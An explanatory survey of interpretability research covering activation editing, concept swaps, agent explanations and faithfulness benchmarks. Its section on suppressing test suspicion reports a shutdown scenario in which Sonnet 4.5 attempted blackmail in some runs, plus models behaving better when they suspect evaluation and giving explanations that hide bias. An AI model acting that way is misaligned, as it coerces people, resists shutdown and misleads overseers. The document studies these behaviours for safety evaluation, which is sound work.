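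1. Rewrite the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese".
2. Run the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, and subtract the first result from the second to get a direction Δ.
3. Rescale Δ and add it to the model's activation at the line break: h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖
4. Let the model write the second line.

One edited couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The number α sets the length of the edit relative to the activation. Once α reached 0.5, lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. However, an edit half as long as the activation is not small.

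The edit worked in only about half the attempts, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons. The plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

There is some evidence for the first reason. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located that model's planning. Haiku 3.5 is a different model with its own NLA, so the other two reasons may still apply to Opus.

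The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token at the end of that line, and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit, and every answer was still a number.

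This is better evidence that the edit changed something the model used to choose its answer. A stricter control would use a "penalty" direction from a text unrelated to even numbers, because a general concept of punishment might also make the model more obedient. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

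### When the description is false

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call *confabulation*. For one passage about Korean history, the description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

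Other researchers later trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much the descriptions depend on the summaries that the two models start from. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. In another run, they told Claude to write false summaries. The finished NLA had an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained on normal summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were accurate, compared with 7.6%.

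A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true. This may be because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is enough to rebuild much of the activation. The test used a small model and less training data than Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Its claims held up 64% of the time for themes, 28% for particular people or things, and 24% for details.

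If a description contains a confabulated claim, editing that claim can give misleading results. Suppose the description of a loan decision includes "the applicant is divorced", although the model never represented this. If an analyst changes "divorced" to "married", the reconstructor still returns different activations for the two versions, and the difference may well change the decision. This would show that the model can respond to marital status, but not that it did so in this case. Before editing a claim, the analyst should check that it recurs across tokens and that another method, such as a concept vector, also detects it.

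### The Jacobian lens and concept swaps

Gurnee and colleagues' method has less room to invent things, because it uses a fixed calculation instead of a written description. For each layer, it measures how a small change in an activation would change the last layer, at the same token or any later one, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model's own matrix W turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible token. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction at the earlier layer that corresponds to one token. The further an activation points along the direction for "spider", the more it inclines the model, on average, to output "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives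 like J.

To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each direction the activation contains and exchange the amounts. If it contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit is

h′ = h + 2.5(v_ant − v_spider)

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. In one example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" ranks high in the lens at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap at every token, the model answers 6.

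The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the animals would only have swapped the answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it.

Across 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about several properties, including the capital, the language and the continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the lens before the edit, especially numbers. The lens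 also has directions only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words.

The lens can also change a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 ended one couplet with "the coming fight". When the planned word was changed from "fight" to "light", it wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed to fit too. This result is cleaner than the "mouse in the house of a cat" example, but it is only one case.

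### What stays the same after a swap

Gurnee and colleagues used several requests to test both the Spanish passage and a passage with lines of about 46 characters. For the second passage, the swap replaced line lengths in the forties with the corresponding lengths in the sixties.

| Passage | Request | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Name the language | Spanish | French |
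| Spanish | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Spanish | Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Spanish, with a French sentence added | Does the language change partway? | yes | yes |
| Lines of equal length | How long are the lines? | 46 | 65 |
| Lines of equal length | First letter of that number | F | S |
| Lines of equal length | Continue the passage | usual line breaks | same line breaks |

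The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The edit changed what the model reported and what it inferred from the concept, but not the processing that Gurnee and colleagues call automatic. In the language test, their swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still have identified the language from the passage. The line-length test is more convincing because the swap covered every token.

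Such an edit changes the part of a concept's representation that the model uses to report the concept, but leaves most of the rest in place, so writing that "the concept was changed" claims too much. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's representation into the part that a few lens directions can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

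A more accurate explanation would be "if the language that the model could report had been French, it would have named Hugo". It also matters which output the analyst checks. Suppose she swaps "woman" for "man" inside a hiring model and asks for the applicant's gender. The model outputs "man", so the edit seems to have worked. If the hiring decision doesn't change, gender could still have played a role in it, because the decision could depend on the part she didn't edit, just as the line breaks did. To test whether the decision was fair, she would still need to change the application itself.

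Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a swap can affect an arbitrary task. They suggest that one could define "automatic" processing as whatever doesn't depend on the lens directions. But then it would be true by definition that swaps spare automatic processing, and we would learn only from the individual experiments.

Their paper's name comes from a theory of the human brain, in which information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available for speech and reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, based their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. These discussions made their commentary well informed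 but not fully independent, because the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, another response that Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens finds something significant in models whether or not the comparison with the brain holds. It also warns that it is easy to read too much into interpretations made after the results are in. Counterfactual explanations don't need the comparison with the brain, because they depend on whether a swap changes the answer. The warning does apply to them, since it is easy to call a task automatic after a swap has failed to change the answer.

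### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Developers test how their models behave in tempting situations, but a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Developers therefore want to know what it would have done without the suspicion. Telling the model that the situation is real could easily make it more suspicious.

One option is to make the prompt more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted help identifying a compound they had just made in the lab. They counted how often NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test. The rate was the same or lower with the rewritten prompts in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

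The other option is an activation edit. The researchers found a direction by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. Subtracting this direction at every layer also lowered the rate in all six evaluations they tried. They kept the edit to a tenth of a typical activation's length, a strength that had generally left the text coherent. The new prompts also changed the question's tone and format, and the activation edit may have affected more than the suspicion. The rate is only a relative measure, so 20% does not mean that the model was 20% sure it was being tested.

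Gurnee and colleagues also measured behaviour, using a scenario from earlier safety research. Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for these and about 25 related tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every token position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the edit.

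| | Unedited | Suspicion removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The model typically began by calling the situation a test of its ethics, and then declined to act. With the edit, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs it decided that blackmail was its only option, which an evaluator who saw only the unedited runs would have missed.

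Gurnee and colleagues add that the edited model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail would be wrong whatever situation it was in. They conclude that the suspicion only partly caused its good behaviour. They don't claim that the lens can reveal every harmful plan, since a well-practised one might run automatically, like the line breaks, and never appear in it.

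It is also unclear which counterfactual the edit tests. Removing "fake", "hypothetical" and "experiment" makes it harder for the model to represent anything as fake, including a forged email or an empty threat. This is different from making the model believe the emails are real, and it might itself lead to worse decisions. Removing the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the increase in blackmail comes from general damage. A more realistic scenario, with no activation edit, would show whether the model also attempts blackmail when it can still doubt what it reads.

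## Explaining the choices of agents that act over time

The assistant in the blackmail experiment made a single decision, but it had read the emails earlier and expected a shutdown later that day. Such decisions are typical of an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Much of the research on explaining agents concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, or *state*. The rule it learns is its *policy*.

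Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that searching for the nearest state in which an agent would act differently misses many of the causes of its behaviour. Such a search treats the policy like any other classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze turns right because it picked up a blue key some moves ago and has to reach the blue lock, so the reason for the turn includes both a past event and a future goal.

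They distinguish five things that could have been different. The table applies them to an invented version of their taxi example, in which a driverless taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expected.

| What changes | The taxi would have taken the shorter route if ... |
|---|---|
| Observed features | its cameras had shown less traffic ahead |
| Goal | it had been taking this passenger home before collecting another |
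| Objective | it had given speed more weight than fuel |
| Outside event | a fallen tree had not blocked the shorter road |
| Social expectation | people had not expected taxis to avoid the school at closing time |

Only some of these will be true of any one trip, and a search that changes only the observed features can't find the others. The methods available in 2022 changed only those features. They also explained single actions, such as a slight turn of the wheel, whereas a passenger wants to know about the route.

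If the developers programmed an agent's goal as a separate setting, they can easily change it and run the agent again. A network that learned from a single reward has no such setting, so they would first have to find the goal in its activations, as with any other concept. Examples are also hard to find, because an agent has no fixed training set to search. Developers can collect states by letting the agent run, but an agent pursuing one goal may never visit the states it would have reached under another.

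### Counterfactuals the agent can reach

Two states can look almost the same and still be many actions apart. Gajcin and Dusparic give a chess example in which an algorithm had to find a position similar to the original where a particular move would be best. The position it found differs very little from the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search over sequences of actions instead of states. For a sequence A that starts in the present state, their method minimises

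L = αR + βF + γS

R measures *reachability* by the number of actions in A, rescaled to between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the desired action at the end of the sequence. S matters when the environment is partly random, and the method estimates it by playing the sequence out several times.

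Suppose the three terms have equal weight and 20 actions count as R = 1. One sequence has two actions, each of which the agent would choose with probability 0.3, and it leads to the desired action half the time. Its total is 0.10 + 0.91 + 0.50 = 1.51. Another sequence has four actions, each with probability 0.8, and it leads to the desired action nine times out of ten. Its total is 0.20 + 0.59 + 0.10 = 0.89. The method prefers the longer sequence because its total is lower: the agent is more likely to follow it, and it is more likely to work.

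To find good sequences, RACCER builds a tree from the current state by trying every available action and adding the resulting states. It then extends one branch at a time, favouring branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. After 300 rounds, it keeps only the states in which the agent would choose the desired action and returns the best one.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a small game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they may grow back after the agent chops them down. They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses an image generator to turn a state into a similar one in which the agent would act differently. Only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were valid, and 76% were possible under the rules of the game. All of RACCER's were both valid and possible, because its search follows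 the rules and filters out invalid results. But RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

They also ran a study with 121 people, each of whom saw explanations from one of the methods. For each of ten states, participants learned what the agent did and saw two other states, one in which it would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. They then predicted its actions in ten new states, and repeated the exercise with a second agent. Those with RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the other group. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either kind helped.

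The two agents had different priorities. One walked around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. When participants had to pick the agent that suited a given priority, RACCER's group was right 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. These poor results are unsurprising, because both methods change the state but keep the objective fixed. A counterfactual about the objective, such as "If cost had mattered less, it would have chopped down the wall", would have answered the question directly.

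Requiring counterfactual states to be reachable helps someone who wants to know what to do next. An auditor may learn more from an unreachable state, such as the same grid with the dragon in another corner, because it isolates the effect of the dragon's position. Ruling out such states is like holding race fixed in counterfactuals for a credit model, which gives better advice but can hide what the decision depended on.

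### Why not another plan?

People often question an agent by proposing an alternative. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) answers such questions using concepts that the user supplies. Its main example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to climb down, jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left through the skull, or attack it (an action the researchers added to the game).

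The user first lists concepts that might matter, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and a classifier for each one learns from examples to detect it in a game state. The system then runs the user's plan in the agent's own model of the game. If the plan fails, the system looks for a missing *precondition*, a concept that must be present for the action to work:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed.
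2. Sample other states near the two plans, using random walks.
3. Whenever the action works in a state that lacks one of the listed concepts, cross that concept off.
4. Give one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. If none remains, report that the user's list is incomplete.

Suppose the list at the skull is "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". If the agent can walk left across an empty floor without the key, that one sample rules out the ladder and the key as requirements. So the explanation is that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left.

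The attack plan works but costs too much. To explain this, the system looks for the lowest cost of an action across all sampled states that contain a given concept. It finds that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, which shows that the plan is worse than the agent's plan, which costs 20. The system mentions more concepts only if the costs found so far don't exceed the cost of the agent's plan.

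The researchers chose ten concepts for each of two game screens, and the classifiers were right 99.7% of the time on average. The search found the correct precondition for all four failed plans they tried. Because classifiers make mistakes, the search also estimates how likely each answer is to be right. This estimate was only 0.51 for one plan because the missing concept is present in most states. Finding it wherever the action worked was therefore weak evidence that the action requires it.

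Sreedharan and colleagues then had students play a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing. Whenever a push failed, 23 players saw the missing precondition and 25 saw a map highlighting the relevant parts of the screen, which always included the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. The difference is large, but the first group had in effect learned the hidden rule, while the map showed only where to look. In another test, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation with a precondition to one that named only the failed action, and 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation of cost.

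The explanation implies the counterfactual that, without the skull, the agent could have walked left. This is true only if no other precondition was missing, and the system deliberately names just one missing precondition. The explanation also describes the agent's model of the game more than the agent itself. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons soundly from its model. An agent that jumped over everything out of habit would get the same explanation, although the skull had nothing to do with its choice.

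### What a learned reward function rewards

Developers often can't write down exactly what they want an agent to do, so they train a network to infer a reward function from demonstrations or human judgements, and then train the agent to maximize that reward. If the inferred reward function doesn't match what the developers want, the agent will pursue the wrong goal.

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain a learned reward function by showing two short paths that start in the same state, each with its average reward. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives 4 and a car that swerves receives 2. From this pair alone, a viewer can't tell whether the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

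Their search scores each pair on six criteria and adds up the scores with adjustable weights:

- Validity is the difference between the two average rewards.
- Proximity is how similar the two paths are.
- Diversity is how much the pair differs from pairs already shown.
- State importance is high if the paths start where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- Realism is high if the second path earns a high reward compared with the first, because an agent trained on this reward would be likely to take it.
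- Sparsity favours short paths.

The criteria conflict. Longer and more different paths tend to differ more in reward, so validity works against both proximity and sparsity.

The researchers tested the pairs on a simulated burning building, where the original reward was 10 points for each person rescued and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. One network learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations. A second network, the observer, was then trained to learn that function from 800 pairs. On new paths, the correlation between the observer's predictions and the real rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in those rewards. Observers trained on randomly generated pairs did much worse.

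The observer also received 46 hand-defined features, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher, so unlike a person, it never had to work out which concepts might matter. But a person can process far fewer pairs and features at once than the network can. Validity contributed most to making the pairs informative for the network, and sparsity contributed little or nothing, but Wehner and colleagues warn that this may not hold for people. They tested no human observers and only one reward function.

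### Chess concepts without names

A viewer can describe what the swerving car did, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may use concepts for which nobody has a word. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although the network was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

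Their method, which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), uses the fact that AlphaZero explores many lines of play before it moves. It compares the line AlphaZero chose with one it rejected from the same position, and assumes that the chosen line contains more of some concept. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, it looks for a vector v, with as small a sum of absolute entries as possible, such that

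v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A vector of zeros meets this condition, so in practice the inequality must hold by some margin. The inequality is reversed if AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Rejected lines that branch off at later moves add further conditions, which make it less likely that v reflects a coincidence. This method gives a concept vector without labelled examples.

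Most vectors found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves, trained it on positions that exemplify the concept, and tested it on other such positions it had not seen. They kept a concept only if this version improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

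The second filter compares 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. It keeps a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct its vector more accurately than those from human games can. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts would survive both. "Novel" here means only that a concept is harder to express using activations from human games, and a strong player might still understand it.

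Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. A chess player would understand this plan but be surprised that it is right in this position. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero lacks the habits human players form early about which ideas belong in which positions.

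The study had four players and compared them only with their own earlier results, so it is hard to tell how much they learned about particular concepts and how much about AlphaZero's style in general. The test on the early version of AlphaZero separated the two by using unrelated positions, and giving such positions to a second group of players could do the same.

Examples can teach a player to recognise a kind of position and act on it. But they don't give her a claim she can dispute, as a dermatologist can dispute "the border is irregular", and two players may draw different lessons from the same set. The examples could still support a counterfactual explanation, such as "with less of what these ten positions have in common, AlphaZero would have captured on h5". To check this, researchers would reduce the concept vector in AlphaZero's activations and see whether AlphaZero takes the pawn.

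## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

Reducing a concept vector in AlphaZero and watching its next move would test one explanation of one decision. To judge a method that produces explanations, researchers need many cases in which they already know how much a concept matters to the model. The usual yardstick is the causal concept effect. For a model with output f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

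E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over all cases, and "do" means that someone sets the concept rather than selecting cases that already have it. As before, the only other things that change are those the concept causes. For a single case, the effect is the model's output for the changed version minus its output for the original.

### Bad service and bad food

Suppose an invented model scores restaurant reviews from 0 to 1, and the score depends only on what they say about service and food.

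| | Good food | Bad food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Bad service | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The averages depend on how often each kind of review occurs. Restaurants with bad service tend to have bad food too, so half of the reviews that mention bad service also mention bad food, compared with a fifth of those that mention good service.

Reviews with bad service therefore score 0.45 lower on average. But changing only the service from good to bad lowers the score by 0.30, whatever the review says about the food. The other 0.15 comes from differences in the food. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which happens when something that tends to occur with the concept also affects the output and distorts the comparison.

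An explanation method that estimates the effect as 0.10 is off by 0.20, while the plain difference between the averages is off by 0.15. A sophisticated method can therefore do worse than a comparison we know to be biased.

### Counterfactuals written by people

With real reviews, the hard part is getting a version in which only the service has changed. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked for versions in which the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned. For example, a worker might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

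The researchers then trained BERT to predict star ratings and ran it on both versions of each review. Changing the service from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars on average, while the ratings people gave rose by 0.98. An explanation of BERT is therefore accurate only if it puts the average effect of this change at 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 is the correct figure for people.

Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods, including one based on the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues. None of them performed better overall than simple matching with an existing review, though a method that erases a concept from the activations did as well as matching at estimating the direction of the effects. The comparison somewhat favored matching, because it started from the exact change to be estimated, such as from bad to good, while the concept vectors represented only "service".

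### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

Gat and colleagues later found that counterfactuals written by a language model did even better on CEBaB than matching. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) doubt that this result shows much about causes. Crowdworkers and language models both change a text by editing a few words, so a language model may score well because it edits the way people do.

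Their alternative is to invent a small world whose causes they know. They wrote equations for three such worlds, which produce interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts on a medical forum, and personal statements from job applicants. Each pair of texts comes about as follows:

1. The equations set the value of every concept from the concepts that cause it, plus some random noise.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a few facts about the writer, and an outline, always choosing the most probable next token.
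3. The researchers change one concept, keep the noise, and recalculate everything that the concept causes.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values, with the same facts and outline.

For example, the equation for a nurse's department is 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number. G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and R is a code for race from 0 to 3. For a man with race code 0 and noise of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If he were a woman, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. This change appears in one of the published pairs, where a psychiatric nurse named James becomes a woman in intensive care.

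Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Three were small models trained on the invented data, and the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were not. The table shows each method's average error, which combines mistakes about the direction and the size of an effect. It also shows how often each method put the effects of two changes in the right order. Guessing would get the order right about half the time.

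| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 65% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erasing the concept from activations (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

The best method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task, and one of the five models being explained was also a DeBERTa network trained on that task. This gave the method an advantage that it would often lack in practice. Its error was 0.16 for the DeBERTa model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not much better than the 0.52 from matching on predicted concepts.

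Rewriting was at a disadvantage because the language model that did it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to predict what else a change of gender would alter without being given the equations of the world that the matched texts came from. The researchers also didn't use the best of the four prompts they had compared. On the job applications, asking Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the prompt they chose, but this difference is too small to change the ranking.

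### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept, adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the possible labels. On the job applications, GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender and 0.42 for race, while the three trained models scored 0.36–0.43 and 0.52–0.74. Toker and colleagues think developers deliberately reduced GPT-4o's sensitivity to demographic concepts during its later training.

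That may be so, but these figures can be explained without it. The three small models learned from labels that depended on race and gender, and GPT-4o did not, so we would expect it to respond less to both even if nobody had tried to make it fair. GPT-4o also wasn't less sensitive in every case. Its score for race in the nurse interviews was 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above the 0.48 that the equations imply. And annotators could find or infer only 85% of the concept values in the job applications, so some applications may not reveal the applicant's race or gender.

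### What a stipulated causal model can settle

Toker and colleagues argue that the explanation has to be true of the model rather than the world, so it doesn't matter that an equation multiplying a race code by 0.4 is not a credible theory of nursing. If the model responds to a concept, a good method should detect it, whether or not the concept matters in real hospitals.

This justifies using the benchmark to compare methods, but the "right" answers still depend on the equations. Suppose a model reads only the nurse's department and ignores gender. If gender affects department in the equations, then gender has an effect on the model's output. Deleting that link would reduce the effect to zero without any change to the model. An auditor looking for direct discrimination would have to hold the department fixed, which LIBERTy's scores for gender don't do.

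Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make these dependencies explicit by basing an explanation on the model being explained, a mapping that turns concepts into an input, and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o is the mapping and the equations are the causal model. An explanation is true only relative to the mapping and the causal model, so its reader has to know and share those assumptions. When many different equations fit the data, Bjøru and colleagues suggest calculating the answer for all of them and reporting the range.

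They also use a measure that is closer to a counterfactual explanation than an average effect. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that changing a concept would have produced the other label, in a case that now has neither the changed concept nor that label. Suppose the review model labels every score above 0.5 "positive", and every positive review that praises the service also praises the food and scores 0.90. Making the service bad lowers the score to 0.60, which is still positive, so the probability is 0. If the cut-off were 0.7, the same change would always flip the label, and the probability would be 1. The causal effect on the score is 0.30 in both cases, so a method could estimate that effect perfectly and still be wrong about whether the label would have changed.

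### What a model cites and what moves its answer

A language model can also explain its answer in its own words, and these explanations usually mention concepts. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited the candidates' ages, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations did not mention gender in either version.

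To measure such gaps, Matton and colleagues calculate how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when GPT-4o rewrites a question to change or remove a concept, and how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a reason. They do this for every concept in the question, and their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measurements. They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question.

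| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exams | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

These models are now old, and the scores are imprecise. For the stereotype questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always replied that their actions were too ambiguous to tell. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The references to wealth had made it cautious, probably because of safety training. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers but appeared in none of its explanations, while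 the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them.

In a medical case, Claude almost always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. A doctor who checked only Claude's stated reasons would have missed the factor with the larger effect.

The score can mislead in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 has the highest scores, but its explanations hid social bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which mostly hid the model's caution. Second, Claude's answer to the bake-sale question hardly changed whichever concept was changed, so its score of 0.45 there is based on comparing its explanations with differences close to zero. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a question says that a patient is 80 and retired, removing her age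 may barely change the answer because the model can infer her age from her retirement.

### Testing written reasoning from the inside

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally assume that the answer came from it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test this with a sparse autoencoder. A model answers a question once directly and once after reasoning in writing. The researchers pass the activation at the answer position through the same autoencoder both times, and treat the units that are active in both runs as shared concepts. They then subtract the shared units' contribution from the direct run and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

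Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

The researchers ran this test on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions on mathematics, logic and science. Removing the shared units consistently made the answer much less likely, with the largest effect in the middle to late layers. Removing the same number of other units at random had almost no effect, even when it changed the activation by the same amount.

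Overlap between the two runs predicted this effect poorly. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. The fact that the same concepts are active with and without written reasoning is therefore, alone, very weak evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

A large Δp doesn't show that the written steps are true either. Wang and colleagues include only questions on which both runs give the same answer, so a shared unit might represent only "the answer is B". Removing it would make B less likely even if the model had made up its reasoning afterwards, and the random controls don't rule this out. The researchers also found shared concepts that mattered to the answer but never appeared in the written reasoning. A stricter test would remove only the concepts that the written steps name and keep any units that represent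 the answer.

### Surprising behaviour in ordinary use

The experiments on CEBaB, LIBERTy and exam questions all begin with a list of concepts and a fixed question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, begin instead with odd things that models do in response to ordinary prompts. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

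1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. Have it run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
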